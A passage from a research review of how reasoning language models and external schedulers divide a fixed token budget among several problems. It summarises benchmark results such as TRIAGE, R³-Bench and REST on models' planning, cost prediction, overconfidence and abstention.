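Because all queries share the same α and β, their utility curves also rise to the same height. CLEAR in effect assumes that the model is equally likely to solve any query once it has enough tokens. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 70.8% of MATH500 and 13.0% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, with solutions that averaged 1,074 and 1,059 tokens respectively. A thousand tokens therefore produced more than five times as many correct answers on MATH500, but the two sets could not be distinguished even with perfect predictions of length.

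Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so predicted length still partly indicates the chance of success. That is probably why shortest-first works as well as it does. But a scheduler that also predicted the chance of success could rank queries by expected correct answers per token.

Predicting whether a second call will help may be harder than predicting its cost. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering*, studied a scheduler that decides which of 150 questions get a second, more expensive call. The first call reads one page of a company filing and the second reads five. Their predictor explained 93% of the variation in the second call's cost, but its predictions of the benefit were worse than guessing the average. When they ranked questions by predicted benefit to find those the second call would correct, the ranking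 scored 0.60, where chance is 0.50.

With a budget of one tenth of the possible extra tokens, a knapsack solver that used predicted costs and benefits reached a quality score of 0.517. Giving it the true costs raised the score only to 0.520, while giving it the true benefits as well raised it to 0.584, so almost all the loss came from not knowing which calls would help.

Predicting token use still helped. Ranking questions by predicted gain per token scored 0.524, compared with 0.490 for predicted gain alone, because the same number of tokens covered 18 calls instead of 11. At half the full budget, gain per token scored lower than gain alone (0.529 versus 0.545), and a simple rule based on how clearly the best page stood out scored 0.565. These results are only loosely comparable to reasoning, since most of the tokens here are text that the scheduler can measure before the call. Reasoning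 length is harder to predict, so better predictions of token use could matter more there.

### Queries that arrive one at a time

CLEAR's price search needs the whole batch. Zhai and colleagues' classifier can handle queries that arrive one at a time. However, like Damani and colleagues' bins, it keeps to the budget only if new queries resemble earlier ones.

On a shared server, a long answer also delays everyone behind it. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, treat that delay as the price. They assume random arrivals, a known mix of six task types and diminishing returns for each type, and choose one reasoning length per type to maximise

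30 × average accuracy − average time from arrival to answer, in seconds.

The solution again uses the Lambert W function. When requests arrive every ten seconds on average, Qwen3-8B should use about 340 reasoning tokens on GSM8K, 345 on BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), 30 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and none on AIME, GPQA or CRUXEval (predicting what code will do).

The zeros result from the chosen weight of 30 and would remain even if the server were idle. On the fitted curve for AIME, the first reasoning token adds accuracy worth 0.003 seconds but takes 0.012 seconds to generate. The assumption of diminishing returns also excludes thresholds, where accuracy improves only after a certain number of tokens. The lengths do not adjust to the current queue.

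*LASER* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of reasoning steps for each request based on the current load and the length of the prompt. The limit is higher for longer prompts and shrinks when more than ten requests are active. With 20 active requests, it is halved. The model may stop earlier if it is confident in a trial answer, and the required confidence falls as load rises.

Average response times fell by 17% to 38% compared with a fixed confidence threshold, while accuracy fell by about one point on average. However, Tang and colleagues recorded running times and accuracy first and simulated the arrivals afterwards, so it is unclear how fully the test captured changes in load. The simulated server finished about one request every three seconds, but even at the lightest load one arrived every two seconds, so the queue would have kept growing. Prompt length is also a weak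 guide to difficulty. When Zhai and colleagues gave more samples to longer MATH questions, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points over an equal split.

Neither of these methods has a fixed total budget. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does set one, but its scheduler chooses which model to call and whether to retry, not how long to reason. The scheduler is given the total budget and the number of tasks, but not their contents. After each call, it compares the cost with that call's share of the remaining budget, then raises the price it applies to costs if the call cost more, or lowers it if the call cost less. It retries a failed call only if the best option's expected benefit, minus its priced cost, exceeds a margin that rises with each failure. Otherwise it abandons the task.

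At the tightest budget, this method solved an average of 216.2 MATH500 problems, compared with 100.8 for the best alternative. Much of the advantage came from giving up on some problems. At twice that budget, removing the rule for giving up cut the number solved from 291.3 to 192.3. Even at the largest MATH500 budget, the 3% of attempted problems left unsolved used 20% of the money.

Qin and colleagues also show why a fixed price can fail when it is uncertain how much of the budget each call will use. Suppose the budget is 7.5 units, and service ends after the call that exhausts it, though that call still counts. A predictable model uses 4 units per call and succeeds 75% of the time. A risky model always succeeds and usually uses 1 unit, but one call in five uses 9. The risky model uses less on average (2.6 units) and succeeds more often, so any fixed price favours it.

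With two tasks left, starting with the risky model is best, solving 1.80 tasks on average against 1.75. With three tasks left, starting with the predictable model is better, 2.55 to 2.44, because a long first call to the risky model would mean losing the other two tasks. With a very long queue, the risky model is better again, 4.16 to 3.70 if every later call also uses it, because the 4 units used by one call to the predictable model could cover several short calls to the risky one.

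Qin and colleagues' scheduler guards against long answers by using a cautious upper estimate of each call's token use instead of the average. It predicts only which of a few length ranges a response will fall into, and four ranges worked about as well as any finer division. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) bases the price for admitting a job on average token use and uses a separate check to reserve enough budget for a long answer.

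None of these studies sets a reasoning length for each arriving query under a fixed total of tokens. Hard caps would help by limiting in advance how many tokens each query could use, but the scheduler would still have to estimate how many later queries will need.

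## How well models plan a division before they start

A model could write the plan itself before it works on any of the problems, instead of relying on an outside scheduler. It would have to judge whether it can solve each problem and how many tokens that would take, then decide which problems to attempt and in what order.

In the earlier example with 12,000 tokens, the model would have to predict that it can solve C, but only with about 8,000 tokens, and that A needs just 2,000. It would also have to limit B to 2,000 tokens so that C fits. Order matters because the estimates may be wrong. If the model works in the order A, C, B, a small overrun eliminates at most B's 20% chance of success, but if C comes last, it could eliminate C's 95% chance.

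### The TRIAGE test

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta test all four judgments together in TRIAGE. They divided 1,299 problems into 45 pools, most with 30 problems. The problems come from AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions on many subjects. In the main test, a model's budget for a pool is half the total tokens it used in recorded runs of the pool's problems, with one run per problem.

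The model lists problems and token amounts without access to the results of those runs, and it gets no feedback before committing to the plan. The tokens it uses to write the plan don't count towards the budget. Each plan gets two scores, one treating the token amounts as advisory and the other treating them as binding.

They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 30 configurations. The models include Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek V3 and GLM 5.1, but none of the largest closed models.

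### Results with half the budget

Mean triage efficiency, on a scale where random order scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, was 0.10 with advisory amounts and −0.60 with binding amounts. Mean normalised regret, the share of the oracle's score that the plans missed, was 0.50 with advisory amounts and 0.88 with binding amounts. Binding amounts lowered efficiency in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and test.

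Scores varied widely between subjects, which the averages do not show. In one set of plans with advisory token amounts, DeepSeek V3 with extended reasoning scored 0.69 on AIME and −0.69 on LiveCodeBench. No configuration was best on all four tests.

A breakdown by Al Nazi and Roy Dipta gives the average share of a pool's problems that met each fate:

| Outcome | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|
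| Attempted with enough tokens, solved | 17% | 5% |
| Attempted with enough tokens, not solved | 25% | 5% |
| Amount below the recorded cost | – | 57% |
| On the list, but the budget ran out first | 26% | 2% |
| Left out, though the recorded run succeeded | 8% | 8% |
| Left out, and the recorded run failed | 23% | 23% |

The models had some idea of which problems they could solve. When the token amounts were advisory, about 40% of the problems they attempted were ones they had solved in the recorded runs, compared with about a quarter of those they left out. But they listed more problems than the budget could cover, and over half of their attempts went to problems they failed.

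With the full budget and advisory amounts, a plan that lists every problem in any order matches the oracle, because all the problems fit. Mean regret was still 0.29, entirely because plans left out problems the model had solved in its recorded run.

### Repairing the token amounts

To find out how much of the binding loss came from the amounts alone, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta took 1,143 half-budget plans and replaced only the amounts, keeping the same problems, order and total budget:

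| Amount for each listed problem | Triage efficiency | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | −0.57 | – |
| An equal share of the budget | −0.13 | 57% |
| Recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 | 89% |
| Advisory scoring of the same plans | 0.21 | 100% |

A planner wouldn't know the recorded token use in advance, but it could split the budget equally without that information. A program that took the model's list of problems and divided the budget equally among them would have done much better than the model's allocation. For 80% of the listed problems, the model allotted fewer tokens than the recorded use, typically about a quarter as many.

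Assigning few tokens to a problem could make sense if a model predicted it would fail. To rule out this explanation, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta built pools for ten configurations using only problems that the same configuration had already solved. The assigned amounts were still below the recorded token use for 79% of the listed problems, and the median amount was 48% of that use. Binding efficiency was negative in 66 of the 71 pools. The models put the problem that needed fewer tokens first in only 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for random order.

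### How much the scoring rules explain

When token amounts are binding, zero is not a fair baseline for a planner without skill, because the random orders in the comparison never have to set amounts. Even the equal split scored below zero. An efficiency of −0.60 therefore does not necessarily mean that the models planned far worse than chance.

A plan that earns nothing also scores lower as the budget grows, because random order then earns a larger share of the oracle's score. Such a plan scores −1 if random order earns half of the oracle's score, and −3 if it earns three quarters. Many binding scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench were close to −0.95 with half the budget and −2.75 with three quarters, as expected if the plans earned almost nothing. Normalised regret doesn't use the random orders, so its rise from 0.50 to 0.88 is better evidence that binding amounts do serious damage.

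The instructions put the models at a disadvantage too. The prompt calls for an "estimate of output tokens required to solve this problem correctly" but doesn't state that a low estimate forfeits the point. A best guess would be too low about half the time, and a model given this rule would add a margin. The prompt also requires the amounts to fit within the budget. The plans listed about 69% of the problems, but the budget was only 50% of the tokens needed for all of them. If the listed problems needed an average number of tokens, even perfect estimates would have had to shrink by a factor of about 1.4 to fit.

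Neither these points nor ordinary variation between runs can account for a typical fourfold shortfall. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the recorded runs, a problem's token use typically varied by 13% of its average. An amount just below what a problem needs earns no credit, but at least half of the amounts that fell short would still be too low if tripled.

Whether a problem counts as solved is less certain than how many tokens it takes. Three repeated attempts all agreed in 83% of cases. The oracle therefore benefits from some luck, which raises regret and lowers efficiency even with advisory amounts. The 0.10 figure probably somewhat understates the models' skill at choosing and ordering problems.

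Scoring against old runs also can't capture whether a model might find a shorter solution if it knew its limit. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by telling three models to solve problems within the amounts from their own full-budget plans. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its amount on 36.6% of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16.0% and Kimi K2.5 on 6.0%. Accuracy rose for all three, but nothing cut them off when they went over, so the test doesn't show what they would have scored under real caps. The results suggest that most of the amounts were too low even for a model that knew about them.

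The exact size of the negative scores therefore means little. There is much stronger evidence that these models greatly underestimate their token use and that their choices vary widely between subjects.

### Extended reasoning and planning

Extended reasoning generally made the models better at solving problems but did not consistently improve their planning. For the ten models with both modes, the published scores at half budget with advisory amounts averaged 0.17 without extended reasoning and 0.16 with it. With extended reasoning, the average rose from 0.01 to 0.21 on GPQA but fell from 0.19 to −0.10 on LiveCodeBench.

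With binding amounts, the overall average fell from −0.41 to −0.81. A likely reason is that extended reasoning makes solutions longer, but the models don't raise their estimates enough to match.

### Predicting success

Other studies test the underlying judgments one at a time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

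Overconfidence can harm a division because a model can exaggerate a 5% chance far more than a 95% chance. Hopeless problems can then look almost as promising as easy ones. If the model overstated every chance by the same factor, the ranking of problems by expected gain per token would stay the same.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average, and perfect judgment would have earned 50 cents per contract. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, so the models earned less than they could have.

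Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's ability to tell solvable tasks from the rest didn't improve, so it had learned mainly to be more cautious. For a shared budget, general caution is less useful than a better ranking of the problems, because tokens saved on one problem help only if they go to a better one.

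Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in both experiments, since a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. In a third experiment, on software tasks too long to solve before estimating, reasoning models predicted their success no better than non-reasoning models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports overconfidence on tasks where models use tools.

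### Predicting cost

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could predict their own token use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real problem reports in software projects. The models could inspect the code and run commands before making their predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low, as in TRIAGE.

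This is difficult partly because token use varies between runs of the same task. Across four runs, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest. That is far more variation than in TRIAGE, probably because coding agents take many steps and reread their growing history at each one.

The prediction itself can be expensive. According to Bai and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used less than 6% of a task's cost to predict it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 32%, while two older Claude models used more than twice the cost of the task. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let three models revise their plans after each problem, replanning in six pools used on average three times as many tokens as solving, counting the text the models had to reread.

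A model's single best guess at how many tokens a task will take may be about as good as a trained predictor's. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4. Before the task began, the model's prediction was off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the paper's predictor was off by 144,000.

The models were much worse at judging how far off their estimates might be. In repeated runs, the ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained only 52.7%. The trained predictor's ranges were about twice as wide and contained 82.0%. A planner that sets binding amounts needs the upper end of such a range as well as a reasonable best guess.

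### Recognising questions that have no answer

The clearest reason to abandon a question is that nobody could answer it from the information given. An example is a question that asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include such questions, some of them made by deleting everything before the final question in science and mathematics problems.

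Two reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models from which developers had trained them. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its ability to decline unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite.

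Al Nazi and Roy Dipta found the opposite when they mixed some of these altered GPQA questions into their pools. The ten models that could run with or without extended reasoning left an average of 26% of the unanswerable questions out of their plans without it and 47% with it. A model could score well by leaving out many questions, but all ten still did better with extended reasoning after a correction for the answerable questions they left out.

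The two tests require different behaviour. In TRIAGE, the model reasons about which questions to attempt, and the instructions explicitly allow it to skip some. In AbstentionBench, it has to work on a question and then decline to answer. The contrast doesn't seem to come from comparing separately trained models. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and asked about Minecraft features added after the models were trained. Without access to reference documents, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant in 8 of 13 models. Many models declared that the feature didn't exist instead of admitting that they didn't know. The finding changes if these denials count as abstentions rather than failures.

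Better detection also doesn't guarantee large savings. Across all 30 configurations in TRIAGE, the plans gave 51% of tokens to unanswerable questions. An even split would have given them about 62.5%, their average share of the pools.

An unanswerable question left in the plan can use many tokens. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even when told to stop as soon as they noticed missing information. The models usually noticed the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, so much of the waste came from continuing afterwards. Training four small models with a penalty for reasoning after they noticed the gap improved correct abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by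 44%.

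## What happens when a model divides the budget within one response

A model that plans in advance has to predict how many tokens each problem will need. If it instead works on all the problems in a single stretch of reasoning, it can start one and decide whether to continue based on how the attempt is going. Two benchmarks from August 2026, R³-Bench and the exams of Fan and colleagues, test how well models do this.

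### Exams with visible points

Fan and colleagues built exams of 5, 10 and 20 olympiad-level questions from Omni-MATH. The prompt gives the points for each question and the number of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. There is no partial credit. Seven models took the exams. Five were fairly small, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two of these were trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and three were from the Qwen3 family. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are much stronger.

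Fan and colleagues measured how many tokens each question received by splitting the reasoning at markers such as "Q3:" and crediting each stretch to the question named in the marker. They counted a question as covered if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches.

The models mostly started at the top of the exam and worked down until the tokens ran out. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.17 with five questions, −0.38 with ten and −0.48 with 20. A question's point value made little difference to how many tokens it received. In the longest exams, the correlation between points and tokens averaged 0.16 for the five smaller models and −0.01 for the two larger ones. The smaller models covered 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest, where about half the questions received no tokens.

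Low coverage can be reasonable on longer exams, which leave fewer tokens per question, so even a good division would abandon more questions. In a test on program code, four of the models had to predict what short Python functions return, with 3,000 tokens for the whole exam, about three times what one correct solution typically took alone. With 20 questions, they covered 21% to 23%, or four to five questions, which is already more than the budget would allow at the usual solution length. If the models failed, it was in which questions they chose, because they took them almost exactly in prompt order (a correlation of 0.99) and the points for each question had no visible effect on how many tokens they used on it.

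### Did the models pick the questions worth most?

Fan and colleagues checked the choice by ranking each exam's questions by value density:

value density = points / tokens the model used on the question alone, or 0 if it got the question wrong.

The token count comes from a separate attempt with a limit of 40,960 tokens. Suppose one question is worth 8 points and took 4,000 tokens, and another is worth 3 points and took 500. Their densities are 2 and 6 points per thousand tokens, so the 3-point question is the better use of tokens. A 10-point question that the model failed even with the large limit has a density of zero.

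For each exam, Fan and colleagues compared the questions the model worked on with the same number of the densest questions. In ten-question exams with random points, the models worked on 59% of the questions on average, so choosing blindly would have produced a 59% overlap. The actual overlap was also 59%. The overlap with the questions printed earliest was 76%.

The cutoff for coverage may make the models look worse here than they were. A question that a model solves in one passage of 150 tokens doesn't count as covered, yet questions that need so few tokens probably have some of the highest densities. This could help explain why the match with the densest list was below chance, at 47% compared with 53%, when every question carried the same points. It could also explain why the match didn't beat chance in the exams with random points. Their questions ran from easy to hard, so starting at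 the top should, if anything, have beaten chance.

The models used a good deal of the budget on hopeless questions. In the same exams, 24% of the questions they worked on had a density of zero, and these took 32% of all the reasoning tokens, or about 1.5 times as many tokens per question as the others. Using some of those tokens may have been reasonable, because a model that failed a question once might solve it on another try.

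Models also persist on failing attempts outside exams. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and reasoning models on the same problems. When a model got a problem wrong, it used more tokens than when it got the same problem right, whereas people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong. When questions share a budget, the extra tokens a model spends on a wrong answer earn nothing and leave fewer for the other questions, while a student who gives up on a question frees time for the next one.

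### When the hard questions come first

Working from top to bottom does no harm if the best questions come first. In one version of the exams, easy questions carried the most points, so listing them first was close to the best order. Fan and colleagues then reversed the order, so that the exam opened with hard questions worth few points.

Averaged over the three exam lengths, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 16 percentage points of the available score and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 19. Both models still mostly worked through the questions in the order the prompt listed them, with a correlation of about 0.6 between a question's position in the prompt and its place in the order of work. They used up tokens on hard questions before they reached the easy and valuable ones.

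The five smaller models were affected less, with average changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.6. For four of them, the order of work depended much less on position once the hard questions came first. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the two went from 0.73 to −0.25, so it tended to start nearer the end. The fifth, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept to the printed order, but it scored under 20% either way, so its score had little room to fall. The two strongest models also mostly kept to the printed order, and their scores fell the most. Fan and colleagues describe all the models as position-driven, which is true on average, but several departed from the printed order when it put the hard questions first.

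### Asking the model to plan

The basic prompt gives the budget and the goal without any advice on dividing the tokens. Fan and colleagues added a reminder that questions differ in difficulty and an instruction to plan token use. For the five smaller models, this raised coverage by 9, 12 and 14 percentage points as the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions. Surprisingly, a hint that the model could skip questions also raised coverage, by 5 to 8 points. A hint about rechecking answers had no benefit and sometimes lowered coverage slightly.

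Planning didn't change the models' priorities. In the 20-question exams, the smaller models' average correlation between a question's position and the order in which they worked on it barely moved, from 0.64 to 0.60, and the correlation between points and tokens fell from 0.16 to 0.08. With the planning instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered slightly fewer questions and followed the printed order more closely.

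The way Fan and colleagues counted coverage may also explain part of the rise. They counted a question as covered once it had two stretches of text. A written plan that goes through the exam question by question gives each question one stretch, and mentioning the question again later, even just to skip it, adds the second.

A model told to use its tokens well must still work out which questions deserve them. The models that Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested typically allotted about a quarter of the tokens that a problem needed. A model that predicts that every question will take few tokens has no reason to skip any, so it spreads its tokens over more questions. If many of those questions require a minimum number of tokens to solve, the model may end up with more unfinished solutions and no more points.

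### Compared with an equal split

An equal split needs no judgment, so it is a useful minimum standard. Fan and colleagues ran each question separately with an equal share of the exam's budget and compared the scores. The exams gave harder questions more points and listed the questions in random order.

| Questions in the exam | Models that did better dividing the budget themselves | Average difference in score |
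|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 7 | +2.6 points |
| 10 | 3 of 7 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | 0 of 7 | −5.0 points |

With five questions, the models' tendency to use many tokens early sometimes helped, because they finished a few questions properly. With 20, every model would have done better if a program had divided the budget equally among the questions and posed them one at a time.

Fan and colleagues point out that this comparison changes two things at once. The program gives each question an equal share of the budget and its own prompt. Separate prompts keep the reasoning about one question from disturbing the next, so they could account for some of the five points.

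### Six-problem contests

R³-Bench compares a model's division of the budget with the best division that the model's own results on single problems would support. Wang and colleagues built 50 contests in each of three fields: olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning (puzzles that a program generates and checks). Every contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. The difficulty labels, which the prompt doesn't reveal, depend on how many tokens three reference models normally use.

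A fixed number of tokens would be generous for a terse model and cramped for a wordy one. Each model therefore first took the contests without a budget, and Wang and colleagues then set its limit at 20% or 80% of its average use. Six models took each contest five times at each limit. These are their average scores without tools, out of six:

| Field | Model, 20% budget | Oracle, 20% | Model, 80% budget | Oracle, 80% |
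|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 3.28 | 3.57 | 4.38 |
| Programming | 0.99 | 2.23 | 2.74 | 3.74 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1.65 | 3.29 | 2.61 | 4.10 |
| All three | 1.72 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 4.07 |

On average, the models gave 1.16 fewer correct answers than the oracle. Quadrupling the budget only narrowed the gap from 1.21 to 1.10. With 80% of their usual tokens, the models solved about as many problems as the oracle did with 20%. The oracle's score includes some luck, but the gap is probably too large for luck to explain all of it.

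The comparison with an equal split is less clear. In the abstract and introduction, Wang and colleagues report that an equal split beat three of the six models at the 80% budget. In the results section, they report four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's tables don't list the equal-split scores, so readers can't use them to check which count is right. Both counts also make the equal split look better than it is, because lucky runs raise its score.

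### Later problems fare worse

The problems in these contests appear in random order, so the last is no harder on average than the first. Yet all six models were less accurate at position six than at position one, at both budgets. The share of problems answered also fell from the first position to the last in every case, and the share cut off by the token limit rose.

At the 20% budget, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their tokens on the first problem, compared with an even share of 16.7%. At the 80% budget, the range was 16.9% to 23.5%, much closer to even, but the decline in accuracy remained.

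Between 41% and 75% of the tokens went to problems that the model got wrong. No solver could avoid all of that waste, since it can't know in advance which attempts will fail, but the oracle's choices suggest a better allocation. Easy problems were half of the contest, but for every model and budget they made up more than half of the set that the oracle funded, and the hard problem received less than its share.

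### Some of the budgets were tiny

A percentage of normal use can be a very small number. These were the limits for all six problems together at the 20% level:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19,161 | 16,800 | 15,500 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 8,317 | 25,500 | 9,303 |
| Hy-3 | 6,141 | 12,243 | 6,345 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,412 | 834 | 10,992 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 472 | 1,054 | 480 |
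| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 287 | 36 |

GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six puzzles, or six tokens each, and 287 tokens for six complete C++ programs. Wang and colleagues had switched off reasoning for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because their developers don't expose the full reasoning text. These two models' final answers also counted toward the budget. For a model with a separate reasoning phase, a second call with reasoning off copied out the answers, and those tokens didn't count.

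The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 therefore measure only how well they can ration short answers, not how they would divide long reasoning. These two models don't cause the overall gap to the oracle. The gap averaged 1.28 correct answers for the four models that did reason and 0.92 for these two.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether generally stronger models miss a smaller share of the oracle's score. They compared five models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. Across 12 combinations of field, budget and access to tools, the rank correlation between a model's place on the index and the share it missed averaged −0.29. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that general capability doesn't explain the gap.

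But with only five models, only a perfect match between the two rankings could have reached significance. At the 80% budget, five of the six correlations were negative, averaging −0.48, so stronger models may waste somewhat less when the budget is moderately tight. The index doesn't predict the gap in this sample, but the sample is too small to show that the two are unrelated.

Nobody appears to have published results on either benchmark for models released since August 2026. So far, researchers have measured little about how the leading closed models divide long reasoning among several problems.

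### Bad division or interference?

A model that works on six problems in one response might lose points even if it divided its tokens perfectly, because the other problems could distract it or an error in one solution could carry over into the next. Separate prompts would remove this interference, whereas fixing a poor division of tokens would take a better scheduler or a better-trained model.

Wang and colleagues tested one form of interference directly by showing a model all six problems but marking only one for it to solve. They made each problem the target in turn and gave the model the largest budget from the single-problem runs. The average loss was 1.1 percentage points across runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max with and without tools.

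Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did 1.9 points better with the other problems in view, and Qwen3.7-Max did 4.5 points worse. Each field had only 60 test cases, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Even if Qwen's loss is real, it is small compared with its gap to the oracle at the 80% budget, which works out to 19 points per problem. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap is 25 points per problem, and distraction explains none of it.

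This control covers the effect of reading the other problems. In a contest, the model also has to solve them, so when it reaches the fifth problem, its context already contains thousands of tokens of its own reasoning about the first four.

### Several problems without a tight limit

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) joined several questions from the same test into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. Each question appeared once in every position, so differences in difficulty can't explain the effect of position. Tokens weren't scarce, because reasoning models could write up to 32,000 and raising the limit to 128,000 made a negligible difference.

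They tested 34 models on seven sets of problems. The table compares accuracy on questions posed alone with accuracy on questions posed together, averaged over four prompt sizes. The prompts held 3 to 12 questions from GSM8K, 3 to 9 from MATH500 or 2 to 5 from AIME.

| Model | GSM8K, alone / together | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% / 96.2% | 97.0% / 92.1% | 81.7% / 52.5% |
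| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.5% / 95.5% | 94.6% / 89.0% | 72.9% / 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5% / 89.1% | 93.0% / 66.8% | 54.2% / 16.5% |
| o4-mini | 93.7% / 93.1% | 90.0% / 82.4% | 73.3% / 49.7% |

These models handled several easy questions at once with almost no loss, but on AIME they lost between 20 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1's answers rarely hit the limit. Its main problems were reasoning mistakes and questions it never worked on, which together made up 42% of its loss. It often concentrated on the first question and left out others, although it was prompted to answer each one. Smaller models more often got stuck repeating themselves or hit the limit.

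As in the budgeted exams, accuracy fell from the first question to the last, and models did worse when the hard questions came first. Pan and colleagues also counted the tokens each AIME question received. Models that coped well used fewer tokens on the first question when others followed it, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the table used many. So models favour early questions and skip later ones even when they have plenty of tokens left. A tight budget makes this habit more harmful but doesn't cause it.

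Training for shorter reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason efficiently scored 88.2% on MATH500 questions given one at a time, compared with 93.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With nine questions in one prompt, it scored 66.0% and the distilled model scored 49.4%. L1-Max, which Aggarwal and Welleck trained to stay within a stated length, outscored a distilled model of the same size by 44.7 points with nine questions.

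Further training for accuracy, by contrast, could make a model worse at answering several questions at once. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, which was trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gained two points on single questions but scored only 38.1% with nine, 11 points below the original model. A developer who compared the two only on single questions would therefore pick the one that does worse on several at once.

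### When sharing a prompt helps

Putting several questions in one prompt can also improve accuracy. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions per prompt from 13 benchmarks. Going from one question to 15 cut average reasoning per question by 76%, from 2,950 tokens to 710, while average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

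Much of the text that the model cut was needless checking. On five questions from the Game of 24, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 21 times when it received the questions separately but only once, on the hardest, when it received them together. Some of the rise in accuracy comes from questions that the model failed when it received them separately, because it never stopped reasoning. One such question was to join the last letters of five names. The model found the right answer early but kept rechecking it for more than 5,000 tokens, until the connection timed out.

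Telling o1 to use no more than 100 reasoning tokens worked much worse than putting five questions in one prompt with no stated limit. On the Game of 24, o1 with the limit still used 1,952 reasoning tokens on average, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 45%. With five questions in one prompt, it used 638 tokens per question and scored 97%.

These results contradict Pan and colleagues less than they seem to, because many of the 13 benchmarks are easy for these models and the two studies roughly agree on easy questions. They differ more on mathematics of medium difficulty. On MATH500, o1 scored 88% with one question per prompt and 91% with 15, a difference of three questions in a sample of 100. The accuracy figures for DeepSeek-R1 need some care because two columns in the paper's table have probably been swapped. The table gives the model 42% on MATH500 with single questions, where Pan and colleagues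 measured 97%.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a shared prompt also makes the model give harder questions more tokens, which would mean it divides a budget well without being told to. Their evidence is thin. Every prompt held questions from a single benchmark, so the model never had to divide tokens between, for example, a grade-school sum and an olympiad problem. The model's only "wait" came on the hardest puzzle, which fits the idea but is a single example.

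### How much of the gap is due to the division

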